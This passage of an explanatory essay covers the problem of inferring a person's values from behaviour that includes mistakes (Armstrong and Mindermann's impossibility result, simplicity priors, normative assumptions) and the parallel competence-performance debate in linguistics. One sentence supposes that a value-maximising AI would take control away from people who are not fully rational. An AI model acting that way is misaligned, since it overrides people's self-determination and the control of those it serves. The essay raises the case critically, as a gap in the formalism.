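These results are proved, but only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *c-reasonable* language, in which none of these conversions adds more than c bits. They need such a condition because complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a billion characters. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as you like. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, plausibly but without proof, that ordinary languages qualify for a small c because the operations are short to write. Finding the action with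 the highest reward, for instance, takes a loop and a comparison.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. To show the same for the other two pairs, they assume that the planner can read the reward function's code, and they only sketch the proof. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair, and limiting the complexity of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow hybrids, such as a diner who is indifferent when rested and greedy when tired. Armstrong later made a similar point about excluding the degenerate pairs by hand. That would take only two bits of information, but other pairs almost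 as bad would take their place, and excluding all of those would more or less mean writing down the sensible pair yourself.

### Is the sensible reading really complicated?

Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the odds, so a pair within 100 bits of the minimum can still be far less likely than the simplest pair. If the sensible pair were the simplest and each degenerate pair were 100 bits longer, the observer would favour the sensible pair over each of them by 2^100 to 1. To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be substantially more complex than the degenerate ones, which they state as a conjecture.

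Their argument for it uses a record of the person's mistakes. For each situation, the record gives the reward of the action the person takes minus the reward of the best action. On the fruit reading, the diner's record is 0 when rested and −1 when tired. The indifferent and greedy pairs give 0 everywhere, and the anti-greedy pair gives −1 everywhere, so a very short program can produce any of these records. On a sensible reading of a whole human life, the record would be long and irregular, with a small loss where someone overpays for a sofa and a large one where they lose their temper with a friend. The record is easy to compute from the sensible pair, so the pair must contain all the information in it. If the record is hard to compute from the policy, then the sensible pair must be longer than the policy, and therefore longer than the degenerate pairs.

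In the 2017 version this was a theorem, but it assumed that the record adds more than 5C bits to the policy, where C is a constant. The reviewer who had objected to the regret theorem called this a strong assumption without justification, and thought the five had been picked to make the proof work. The reviewer also pointed out that C might be large and asked for an upper limit on it. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found the explanation convincing, raised the paper's score, and described the argument about simplicity as the main contribution. The published version still gives no number for c, so the reviewer's request remains a good one.

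The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more basic objection in 2019. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is the sensible pair itself, so that the program stores the person's values and biases and applies one to the other. The degenerate pairs need the policy, so their shortest programs would contain the sensible pair. An observer who tried programs in order of length would then reach the sensible pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not rule this out. The sensible pair's great complexity does not answer the objection, because human behaviour is also very complex and what matters is the difference in complexity between the two.

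Kokotajlo also argued that the reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions. A degenerate alternative is that the universe began as an empty void and has one law, that everything that happened happens. This is barely more complex than the simplest explanation, for the same reason that the indifferent pair is.

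Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict what happens, which is like learning the diner's policy. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists would be finished, but the diner's helper would still have to split the policy into values and mistakes. Kokotajlo was not persuaded, because physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had started differently, and the theory with one law gives absurd answers to that question.

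In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong restates his case more simply. People's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, so the rest has to come from somewhere else. He had earlier made this argument to Kokotajlo by comparing compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and a second file unpacks into the same picture plus an unrelated one, the second file must be larger. This assumes that the added picture is unrelated to the first, whereas Kokotajlo's hypothesis is that the record of mistakes follows easily from the shortest program for the behaviour. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that the lack of any known simple way to do it was evidence against the hypothesis.

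Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture is unproved, and the failure to find a simple method is weak evidence when people haven't found a complete model of human behaviour either. Still, his hypothesis requires human behaviour to come from a compact program with one part for values and another for biases, which would be surprising in a brain that evolved. The shortest program might describe neurons and how they learn, with no component identifiable as the reward function. Kokotajlo suspects that simplicity won't be enough, for much the same reason. He expects better theories of the mind to have many components, and thinks people will have to argue about which of them an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass.

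Finding that people's values are simpler than they look wouldn't help much. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that they are simpler, because many values follow from others. Someone who sees Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. Deriving some values from others in this way shortens the reward function. But if it also makes her behaviour easier to describe, it shortens the degenerate pairs too, since they are built from the policy. The inference about Miriam also relies on an assumption about her planner, namely that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

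Kokotajlo objected that if simplicity can't separate a pair from its double negation, it can't separate any theory from a doubly negated version of itself, and yet simplicity works well enough elsewhere. Even if he is right, the negated pairs are still a problem. In those other cases, the two versions agree about everything anyone wants to know, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen. Simplicity may not even favour the sensible pair, despite the extra minus signs in the other. "Take the dessert with the highest number, where fruit has 1 and cake has 0" and "take the dessert with the lowest number, where fruit has −1 and cake has 0" both choose fruit and are about equally long. Which is shorter depends on the details of the language, so it would be reckless to let length decide whether a helper gives somebody what they love or what they hate.

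### Watching her in every environment

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when the observer knows the planner, behaviour determines the reward function up to a potential for each state. Watching the person in a second, different environment can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Both results assume that the planner is known, so they don't show that watching the person in more environments would also reveal the planner.

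Observing choices in more environments doesn't settle the question, as the diner whose dessert affects how she feels the next day shows. On one account, she cares only about being rested, and she orders fruit less often once dessert no longer affects the next day. On another, her beta is −1, so she chooses worse options exponentially more often, and she values a rested day at 1 less than a tired one. Fruit is then worth 0.9 less to her in the first environment, but because she favours the worse option, she still orders it at 71 lunches in 100. In the second environment she still orders it at 50. The two accounts agree in every other environment too, because the second reverses both the value of each option and her response to it.

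Observing a person in more environments does not resolve the ambiguity. We can treat the environment as part of the situation, so that "tired, in a restaurant with no cake" is one situation and "tired, on holiday" is another. A single policy then covers what the person does in all of them. The theorem applies to this larger policy just as it did to the diner's two choices, and it already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a much narrower setting, where a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. Looking inside the person might help, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggest with an example about a poker player, but that goes beyond observing behaviour.

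### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which let an observer prefer one pair of planner and reward function to another when both produce the same policy. Since the two pairs predict the same observations, the observer cannot learn these assumptions from observation. The easiest way to write one down is as a change to the prior over pairs, although this may not be the most practical.

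We can infer what the diner values if we assume that she chooses the dessert she values more when she is rested, and that her being tired doesn't change which dessert that is. Together these assumptions imply that she values fruit more and that choosing cake is a mistake. If the first assumption were about tired lunches instead, they would imply that she values cake more. Most people would find the assumption about rested lunches more plausible.

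The softmax model is a normative assumption too, at least when someone uses it to decide which choices were errors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead assume that the person's choices improve over time, with either the average regret shrinking towards zero or the person converging on the best softmax policy. They can then prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward function, but they also prove that in other cases no guarantee is possible even with this assumption.

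Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a spelling bee contestant who gets the word "normative" wrong, swears, says "I'm such an idiot", goes red and looks down. It's obvious to a person watching that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. Formally, though, these reactions are just more behaviour, and a suitable planner would make them fit a contestant who wanted to lose. An observer could assume that expressions of shame or regret are evidence about what someone values. This assumption would have to be worded carefully, because a system that simply tried to minimise shame might prevent people from ever attempting anything difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions will cover many cases, so that people don't have to label every instance of shame by hand. Simplicity helps again here, because it's simpler to suppose that most episodes of shame mean similar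 things than that each means something different.

Identifying manipulation also requires an assumption. If a manipulative advert gets people to buy a product, a naive system will conclude that they like it. The buyers may be rational and really want the product, or the advert may have pushed them to act against values that haven't changed. On the second account, Armstrong and Mindermann can define manipulation as putting people in situations where their behaviour leads to high regret. But under this definition, a system that knew people's true reward function and tried to maximise it would have a reason to take control away from anyone who isn't fully rational, since their own choices would earn less reward. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

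People make these assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose to take rather than a fact about the agent, and that they feel like a fact because humans instinctively take much the same interpretation. He adds that a superintelligent AI with all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behaviour could conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong. Someone who thinks that people really have values would say that the AI had missed something. Either way, we would need to give the AI the human interpretation or some way of learning it.

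It is unclear how much information an AI would need beyond human behaviour. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that an AI that already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. This would be far easier than writing out a theory of human error, and today's language models have at least been trained on such research. But the AI would inherit the researchers' judgements about what counts as a mistake, such as some reviewers' classification of cake among "suboptimal food choices".

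## How linguists separate knowledge of a language from errors in using it

Linguists face a version of the diner problem. They want to know the rules that a language's speakers know, but their evidence is what speakers say and how they react to sentences, and both contain many mistakes. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky describes the task as working out, from how people use their language, the system of rules they have mastered, and he notes that a child learning to talk faces the same task.

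Children can separate a language from errors in using it. Tienson (1983) notes in *Linguistic Competence* that they hear false starts and slips of the tongue and grow up knowing that these are mistakes, though adults rarely if ever tell them so. They probably don't learn this from the speech alone. By the reasoning of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, almost any grammar would fit what a child hears if it were paired with a strange enough theory of slips, so children must bring some assumptions of their own. Chomsky has argued that they are born with many of these assumptions.

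### Competence and performance

Chomsky writes that linguistic theory is mainly about an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and lives in a community where everyone speaks alike. Limited memory, distraction, shifts of attention and errors in applying the knowledge do not affect this person. He describes the errors as "random or characteristic", which is close to the distinction between random error and bias. Averaging out the noise in people's speech is therefore not enough to identify competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, because all speakers can make the same mistake.

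Performance, the actual use of a language, would directly reflect competence, the knowledge of that language, only in an ideal speaker. Real speech is full of false starts, broken rules and sentences that change course halfway, and competence is only one of its causes. Competence corresponds roughly to the diner's reward function, and memory, attention and slips correspond to the planner.

Linguists describe competence with a *generative grammar*, an explicit set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences and how the words in each sentence fit together. Speakers can't recite these rules, and Chomsky thinks most of them are beyond the reach of consciousness. He also thinks people can be wrong about their own knowledge of their language. He compares this with vision, where a theory has to explain what people see rather than what they say about it, although their reports may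 be very good evidence.

Tienson thinks a grammar describes processes that exist in every real speaker and that produce knowledge of a sentence on the spot, as long as nothing else in the mind interferes. He therefore rejects the comparison between the ideal speaker and a frictionless plane, a useful fiction that no real object matches. The ideal gas laws describe how a gas would behave in perfect conditions, not any component inside a real gas. In *Generative linguistics*, Collins (2023) notes that Chomsky appeals to an ideal speaker but denies that a grammar is a model of a speaker at all. Collins resolves this tension in much the same way as Tienson, arguing that a speaker stripped of everything except the grammar is no longer a speaker, whereas a pendulum without friction is still a pendulum.

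If competence is a real part of the speaker's mind, calling a sentence an error means that the speaker knew better and something got in the way. The word would tell us little about the speaker if competence were only a standard that linguists found convenient. Critics of the distinction between competence and performance mostly dispute whether any such separate part of the mind exists.

Chomsky also distinguishes *acceptable* sentences from *grammatical* ones. A sentence is acceptable if it is "perfectly natural and immediately comprehensible without paper-and-pencil analysis", and grammatical if the rules of the language generate it. Both are matters of degree. Acceptability belongs to performance, because it depends on memory, intonation and style as well as on grammar. One of his examples, "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", is grammatical but not very acceptable.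 By the time listeners hear "up", they have nearly forgotten "called". The speaker can avoid this by saying "called up" at the start.

### Three sentences about a rat

The standard example of a grammatical sentence that sounds terrible takes two steps to build.

- The rat died.
- The rat the cat bit died.
- The rat the cat the dog chased bit died.

To get from "The rat died" to "The rat the cat bit died", a speaker adds a relative clause, "the cat bit", straight after "the rat". English has a rule that allows this, which we can write roughly as

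noun phrase → noun phrase + (noun phrase + verb)

where the part in brackets is the relative clause. The relative clause contains a noun phrase of its own, so the speaker can apply the rule again. Applying it to "the cat" puts "the dog chased" after it, and gives

The rat [the cat [the dog chased] bit] died.

"The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" means that a dog chased a cat, the cat bit a rat, and the rat died. Linguists call this pattern *centre-embedding*, because each new clause goes into the middle of an existing one.

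Hardly anyone can follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it. But the rule that produces it, placing a clause after the noun it describes, also produces "The rat the cat bit died", which is slightly awkward but perfectly clear. A linguist who accepts the shorter sentence and calls the longer one ungrammatical therefore has to add a restriction to the rule.

Another explanation is the load on memory. In the longest sentence, the listener hears three nouns before any verb and has to remember them all. The verbs then come in reverse order, with "chased" for the dog, "bit" for the cat and "died" for the rat. In general, n embedded clauses leave n + 1 nouns waiting for their verbs. "The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died" is easy to understand. It describes the same events with the same nouns and verbs, but each noun gets its verb almost at once, so there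 is never more than one waiting.

Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, make this distinction precise by asking what a machine could understand if it stored a grammar but had only a fixed amount of memory. For a fairly simple class of grammars, the best possible machine can handle any number of clauses added at the beginning or end of a sentence, but it fails when clauses are nested beyond a certain depth. With more memory, it can handle deeper nesting using the same grammar. Since human memory is finite and apparently small, they conclude that people should be unable to understand deeply nested sentences without help, as is in fact the case.

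Finite memory may not fully explain why nesting causes trouble. Chomsky thinks that a clause inside another clause of the same type causes more trouble than other kinds of nesting, which a shortage of memory alone wouldn't predict. He suggests, only as a plausible guess, that the mind has a separate procedure for analysing each type of phrase and has difficulty starting a procedure again before it has finished.

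Miller and Chomsky compare knowing a language to knowing arithmetic. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly may still be unable to do many calculations in their head. Most people couldn't multiply 4,786 by 9,327 without paper, for example, but we wouldn't conclude that they only know how to multiply small numbers.

### Four tests for calling something an error

Linguists can't blame memory for every sentence that contradicts their theory, because then no evidence could count against a grammar. Chomsky's arguments and other linguists' practice provide four tests for when blaming memory is justified, though Chomsky doesn't present them as a checklist. Some are stated outright and others only implied.

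**Speakers reject or correct the form on reflection.** Tienson comes closest to stating this one when he says that people who produce a slip of the tongue recognise that it isn't a sentence of their own language. Chomsky relies on such judgements throughout, although he doesn't present them as a test for errors. He says that linguists have very few reliable experimental procedures for discovering what speakers know, and that any new procedure would have to agree with speakers' intuitions in a large number of clear cases before anyone could trust it in unclear ones.

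With centre-embedding, reflection works in the opposite direction, since people reject the sentence at first and accept it later. Collins gives the example "Men women cats dogs bit like marry hate pets", which looks like a list of random words. Brackets make it intelligible:

Men [women [cats [dogs bit] like] marry] hate pets.

Dogs bit some cats, the cats like some women, the women marry some men, and the men hate pets. Collins observes that people can understand the sentence once they are shown where the clauses begin and end, since they already know everything else they need.

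This test has the same weakness as trusting what the diner says when she is rested, because it assumes that the reflective judgement is right. Chomsky's warning that speakers can be wrong about their own language applies to reflective speakers too, so relying on reflection alone would be unwise.

**The difficulty shrinks when people get more time or a memory aid.** Miller and Chomsky state this explicitly, and it is the most impressive of the four. They imagine one device that stores all the rules of arithmetic but has only enough working space for some calculations, and another built to do only those calculations. The two behave identically until they get extra memory. The first can then do more calculations without further instruction, while engineers have to redesign the second. People are like the first device, because they do much better as soon as they have a pencil. As Tienson puts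 it, buying a pencil doesn't increase anyone's knowledge of arithmetic. Writing a sentence down also helps, because the reader can recheck the beginning.

This test doesn't rely on the speaker's opinion, and it separates two explanations that unaided behaviour could never separate. It isn't proof, because an engineer could build a device with one set of rules for working with a pencil and another for working without, and it would match human behaviour in both conditions. We reject the idea that people work this way because it is needlessly complicated, so the test depends partly on a preference for simplicity. Some people may also know their language imperfectly however much memory they have, a possibility that *Real Language Users* finds in some of Chomsky's own remarks. If so, a pencil should help some speakers with the rat sentence but not others.

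**The difficulty matches a limit that researchers can measure separately.** Miller and Chomsky cite Miller's 1956 work showing that people can hold surprisingly little in short-term memory. This evidence for the limit doesn't depend on judgements about embedded clauses. But a proper test would also measure individuals' memory and check whether those who can hold more can follow more deeply nested sentences. Neither Chomsky's *Aspects* nor his paper with Miller does this, so the full test is a reconstruction. In *Aspects*, Chomsky says only that repeated nesting becomes unacceptable because memory is finite.

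Collins describes a rival explanation by Fodor and colleagues (2019), who think the difficulty comes from the sentence's rhythm. Their evidence includes a sentence that divides into three chunks of similar length, "The rusty old ceiling pipes / the plumber my dad trained fixed / continue to leak ...". It is embedded as deeply as the rat sentence, with three subjects before the first verb, but it is much easier to follow. Collins concludes that the difficulty has nothing to do with working memory. That seems too strong, because dividing a sentence into chunks may be one of the ways people save memory. Still, the example is a good reason to measure the supposed memory limit rather than assume it. On either explanation the problem lies in performance, since the rules that build the sentence don't involve rhythm.

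Collins argues that the relative clause rule is simplest with no limit on how often it applies, and that this version also covers other cases. To forbid the longest rat sentence, a linguist would have to keep the whole rule and add a condition such as "unless this would put the new clause in the middle of another relative clause". The condition would make no difference to ordinary speech, because people almost never nest clauses that deeply.

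The limit would also be an odd thing to learn. If people learned a limit for relative clauses because they had never heard deeply nested ones, they should have learned a similar limit for possessives, since long chains such as "Bill's sister's friend's dog's dinner" are rare in speech too. But English speakers don't treat those chains as ungrammatical after the third or fourth link.

Chomsky makes the stronger claim that no particular rule of grammar could exclude the unacceptable sentences. Limiting how often a rule can apply wouldn't work either, because sentences can also become unacceptable when several different rules apply once each. For example, "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" is clumsy even though no relative clause interrupts another.

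Simplicity is more useful here than it was for the diner, because psychologists already need a memory limit to explain mental arithmetic. The linguist can use that limit without adding an assumption, and then choose between a simple grammar and a more complicated one, each combined with the same limit. The diner's observer had only lunches as evidence and had to invent the planner. Linguists who think that people learn how deeply to embed from the sentences they hear are not convinced. They can reply that a limit learned from experience may not need a written condition.

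### Bad sentences that sound good

People reject the rat sentence in error, since their own rules permit it. They also make the opposite error, accepting sentences that their rules forbid.

| | Sounds fine | Sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rules permit it | The rat the cat bit died | The rat the cat the dog chased bit died |
| The rules forbid it | The apartment the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated | The rat the cat died |

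The sentence "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" has three nouns that need verbs, but "the maid" doesn't have one. The complete version has "was cleaning every week" after "sent over". Many readers don't notice that anything is missing, and some need to read the sentence several times before they believe that a verb is missing. Linguists call this the missing-verb illusion.

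Gibson and Thomas published the first study of the illusion in 1999. In their questionnaire, people rated sentences missing the middle verb no worse than the complete versions. Christiansen and MacDonald (2009) later found that people rated the incomplete versions significantly better. Other researchers have found the illusion in French. Gibson and Thomas proposed that it occurs because three unfinished clauses are too much for working memory, so readers lose track of the middle one and no longer expect its verb.

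A linguist who relied only on the ratings would conclude that leaving out the middle verb is grammatical in English, and perhaps even preferred. This would be like concluding that the diner values cake because she usually orders it when she is tired.

The tests still give good reasons to call the omission a mistake. "The rat the cat died" also lacks a verb, and it sounds wrong immediately because it is short enough for people to keep track of. A rule that allowed the omission would therefore have to apply only to sentences too complicated to follow, which would be strange for a language. If somebody asks what the maid did, the gap becomes obvious. The memory explanation is also attractive because it covers both why the complete sentence sounds bad and why the incomplete one sounds good.

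But the study also shows that reflection helps only if it is fairly active. People filling in a questionnaire can presumably reread the sentence, yet the illusion persisted. To find the mistake, a reader has to match each noun with its verb, and few people do that unless they already suspect a problem.

Speakers also produce ungrammatical sentences without noticing, such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The subject is "key", so the verb should be "is", but the plural "cabinets" just before the verb seems to lead speakers to say "are". Linguists call this *agreement attraction*. Collins mentions it among the "errors" that linguists treat as distortions of the underlying system. In Chomsky's terms it is characteristic rather than random, because it happens in a particular kind of sentence and for a recognisable reason.

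A rule that the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject explains why English speakers reject "The cabinets near the door is open". If the verb agreed with the nearest noun instead, they should accept that sentence. The main-noun rule also makes "the key to the cabinets are" a mistake, and a speaker who has just said it will usually correct it if somebody repeats it back slowly.

Counting what people say would probably give the right answer about the key, because most speakers say "is" most of the time, but it can't do so for centre-embedding. Miller and Chomsky point out that people don't use deeply embedded sentences, because they are as hard for speakers as for listeners. Instead of "that the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious", people say "it is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left". A linguist might never hear the sentence in question in a million hours of recordings,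 and would have to ask people about it.

The tests don't always apply together. "Many more people have been to Paris than I have" sounds natural, but it is hard to say what it compares. Collins treats it as ill-formed. The sentence doesn't have a series of unfinished clauses to keep track of, so limited memory isn't an obvious explanation, and it is unclear how pencil and paper would help beyond giving the reader more time to doubt it. The case for calling it an error rests mostly on reflection and the ordinary rules for comparisons. That is probably enough, but the case is weaker than the one for the missing verb.

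### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision, turned the idea behind competence into a general way of explaining the mind. According to *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014), Marr thought a complete theory of any mental ability needs three levels. The highest, which he called the computational theory, specifies what the system has to work out and why. The middle level describes the representations and step-by-step procedures it uses, and the lowest describes the physical machinery.

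For multiplication, the highest level specifies which number is the product of which others, whether they are written in Roman numerals or in base 10. The middle level is a procedure such as long multiplication, and the lowest is the neurons or silicon that carry it out. Marr found only two theories in cognitive science that worked at the highest level. One was Chomsky's theory of competence, and the other was the psychologist James Gibson's account of how vision helps animals get around in their environment. The lower levels cover how people find the structure of a sentence with the memory and procedures they have.

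In this scheme, an error occurs when the lower levels don't carry out what the highest level specifies. The middle level often explains why errors follow a pattern. In Marr's example, base 10 makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 and hard to see whether it is a power of 2, while base 2 does the reverse. Someone working quickly in base 10 will therefore make more mistakes about powers of 2, however well they understand what a power is.

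Marr introduced the highest level because he thought that vision researchers had become too absorbed in the lower ones. He argued that if they found a brain cell that responds only to a person's grandmother, they would know that the cell exists, but not why it is there or how other cells produce its response. Similarly, someone who had mapped every neuron that a child uses in arithmetic might predict that the child will answer 54 when asked for 7 times 8, but would need to know that the child was trying to multiply before calling the answer wrong.

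## Objections to the separation in linguistics, and the tests that answer some of them

Critics have attacked the distinction between competence and performance since the 1960s. The most damaging charge is that it makes a grammar impossible to refute.

### Explaining away the counterexamples

If linguists can call any awkward sentence a performance error, they can defend any grammar. The psychologist Morten Christiansen made this objection in *The (Non)Necessity of Recursion in Natural Language Processing* (1992), arguing that the distinction between competence and performance protects grammars from psychological evidence. The best example is centre-embedding, where linguists keep the grammar and blame memory for the sentences that people can't follow.

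An absurd grammar could survive in the same way. Someone might propose that English verbs always come first, so "Died the rat" is correct, and that a lapse of attention makes everybody say "The rat died" instead. This proposal fails all four tests for an error. English speakers still prefer "The rat died" after thinking about it, and they still prefer it when given a pencil and unlimited time. Psychologists know of no limit on attention that would make people move the verb, and the ordinary rule is simpler.

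Linguists also appeal to performance error less than the objection suggests. According to Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017), in *Priming is swell but its far from simple*, researchers have proposed processing difficulty as the full explanation for very few facts of syntax. The only ones they mention are restrictions on questions and similar constructions that link distant parts of a sentence. Still, the reply to Christiansen depends on the tests, and linguists often call something a performance error without running them.

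The distinction may also have narrowed what linguists study. Enfield (2014), in *A Science of Language Should Be Concerned Only With 'Competence'*, wants linguists to drop the idea in his title. He says they have learned to ignore what people do when they talk, including the ingenious ways they handle hesitations and slips. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but a linguist could accept it and keep the distinction.

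### Judgements are behaviour too

Enfield also says that performance is "ultimately our only evidence for competence". A person who reports whether a sentence sounds right is still performing a task, with limited attention and perhaps a guess about what the linguist hopes to hear. The missing-verb illusion shows that these reports can be badly wrong. Phillips, Gaston and Huang (2021) point out in *Theories All the Way Down* that linguists all know a well-formed sentence can sound terrible, but usually assume that a sentence that sounds fine is well formed.

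One reply is that scientists often study things they can't observe directly. Ziegler and colleagues accept that linguists have to infer the grammar from acceptability judgements, but they think the effects of processing are small enough to treat as noise. Treating them as noise works for random error, but not for a mistake that many readers share, such as overlooking a missing verb.

Another objection is that the judgements in linguistics papers may not be typical. In *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research* (2010), Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko complained that linguists often consult only themselves and a few colleagues, who know which answer would support the theory. For decades, linguists had claimed that "Peter tried to remember what who carried" sounds bad, but that adding "when" at the end improves it. Some theories of questions relied on this contrast. When Fedorenko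 and Gibson asked ordinary speakers to rate such sentences, the extra word didn't help.

To check how common such failures are, Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida tested all 469 judgements about American English in a popular textbook on 440 people without training in linguistics. At least 98% held up (*Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, 2012). Textbook examples may be unusually clear, so Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Almeida (2013) tested a random sample of contrasts from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. About 95% held up, with a margin of error of about five points.

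Gibson, Steven Piantadosi and Fedorenko replied that even a small error rate matters when nobody knows which judgements are wrong. If 5% are wrong and a theory depends on 30 unrelated contrasts, the chance that all 30 are right is 21%. This is a good argument for running surveys, which are cheap. But the replication rates are high enough to show that linguists' data are not mostly wishful thinking.

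High replication rates can't resolve Enfield's point, though, because the missing-verb illusion replicates too. The rates show that linguists judge sentences much as other people do, including making the same mistakes.

### What counts as knowing a language

Other critics think Chomsky left too much out of competence. The anthropologist Dell Hymes coined the term *communicative competence* in 1966 for a wider kind of knowledge that includes what to say, to whom, and when. He thought people would take someone for mad if they could produce any grammatical sentence but paid no attention to the occasion. In *On Communicative Competence* (1972), he proposed asking four questions about anything a person might say: whether the language permits it, whether people can manage it, whether it is appropriate, and whether anybody actually says it. The sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog passes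 only the first test, while a joke at a funeral about the deceased's debts passes the first two but is inappropriate.

Chomsky later accepted that people have *pragmatic competence*, the knowledge of how to use language to suit a purpose, but he kept it separate from knowledge of grammar. He and Hymes could therefore agree on every fact about the person who makes the joke and still disagree about whether it shows a gap in her knowledge of the language. A linguist who studies word order loses little by ignoring tact, but anyone asking whether a remark was a mistake has to say which standard they are using.

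William Labov, who recorded ordinary conversations in New York and elsewhere, objected to Chomsky's description of everyday speech as full of errors. In *The Study of Language in Its Social Context* (1970), he reported that about 75% of utterances were well formed by any criterion. After he allowed for ellipsis (answering "In the kitchen" instead of "The keys are in the kitchen") and edited out stammers and false starts, less than 2% were still ungrammatical. If this is typical, real speakers are much closer to the ideal speaker than Chomsky implied, and children hear far better evidence of the grammar. But to reduce the ungrammatical share from 25% to below 2%, Labov had to treat false starts as slips rather than parts of the sentence. His finding that such errors are easy to remove gives some support to the idea that speakers and listeners distinguish them from the language.

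A more fundamental objection, from usage-based linguists, is that frequency and ease of processing shape linguistic knowledge itself. Joan Bybee describes grammar as the mind's organisation of a person's experience with language. For example, English speakers shorten "don't" most in phrases they use constantly, such as "I don't know", and seem to store the shortened phrase as a unit. On this view, people have never learned to embed clauses deeply, so there may be no unlimited rule whose use is restricted by memory.

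Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, supports this view with a corpus study of 119 genuine examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The deepest, which had three levels, all came from writing, and speech contained practically no multiple centre-embedding. He found no example of the pattern in the rat sentence, where each noun is the object of the next clause's verb. He also found no support for the common belief, which Chomsky had tried to explain, that a clause inside another clause of the same type is especially difficult.

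The low totals fit both views, because Miller and Chomsky also predicted that people would avoid sentences they can't follow. The pattern is more informative, because typical examples have a relative clause attached to the subject of the surrounding clause. This suggests that writers have learned particular ways to embed clauses instead of applying one general rule until they run out of memory. But a writer with a general rule and a sense of style might produce the same pattern.

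The missing-verb illusion provides better evidence for the usage-based view. If it simply came from overloaded memory, it should occur in every language. *Cross-linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses* (Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth, 2016) found that Dutch speakers show the illusion when they read English but not when they read Dutch. German speakers also showed it in English, and earlier work had found that they don't show it in German. Readers presumably have the same memory capacity in both languages. Dutch and German often put several verbs together at the end of a sentence, so their speakers get a lot of practice at expecting them.

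This weakens the explanation based on memory alone, but it doesn't make the English sentence grammatical, since readers still agree that a verb is missing once they notice the gap. Practice can affect both how well people apply a rule and which rules they know. The usage-based argument is weaker when it treats evidence of the first effect as evidence of the second.

### Islands: one bad sentence and two explanations

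"What do you wonder whether John bought?" sounds bad, although it's easy to guess what it means. To understand it, a listener has to connect "what" with the empty place after "bought", where the object would normally go. Linguists call the displaced word the *filler* and the empty place the *gap*. "What do you think that John bought?" has a similar distance between the two but sounds fine, so distance isn't the whole problem. In 1967 John Ross called structures that block the connection *islands*, as if the filler couldn't leave them.

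One explanation is that a rule of grammar forbids the sentence. Aldosari (2015), in *The Role of Individual Differences in the Acceptability of Island Violations*, describes Chomsky's 1973 version of the rule, which lets a filler cross only one clause or noun-phrase boundary at a time. In "What do you think that John bought?", the filler can stop at the start of the inner clause before moving on. In the bad sentence, "whether" already fills that position, so the filler has to cross two boundaries at once.

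Kluender and Kutas proposed the other explanation in 1993, and Hofmeister and Sag developed it in 2010. On this account, the grammar permits the bad sentence, as it does the one about the rat, but people run out of mental resources when they process it. The listener has to hold "what" in memory while looking for its gap, and at the same time attend to the new clause that "whether" opens.

Experimenters try to isolate the island effect with four sentences. Aldosari illustrates this with the ratings below, which are in standard deviations above or below a person's average rating.

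| | Short connection | Long connection |
|---|---|---|
| No island | Who suspects that the boss left her keys in the car? (1.5) | What do you suspect that the boss left in the car? (0.5) |
| Island | Who worries if the boss leaves her keys in the car? (0.7) | What do you worry if the boss leaves in the car? (−1.5) |

With a short connection, the island structure lowers acceptability by 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. With a long one, it lowers it by 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0. The difference, 1.2, is the person's island effect, the drop that remains after subtracting the separate effects of a long connection and a complicated clause. Unfortunately, both explanations predict it. A broken rule would add an extra penalty, and so would a memory that can handle a long connection or a complicated clause but not both.

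In *A test of the relation between working memory capacity and syntactic island effects*, Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips (2012) compared people with different working memory capacities. If island effects occur because the sentences overload memory, people with less working memory should show larger effects. If they occur because the grammar forbids the sentences, capacity shouldn't matter. The researchers tested over 300 English speakers in two experiments on four types of island, including the "whether" and "worry if" types.

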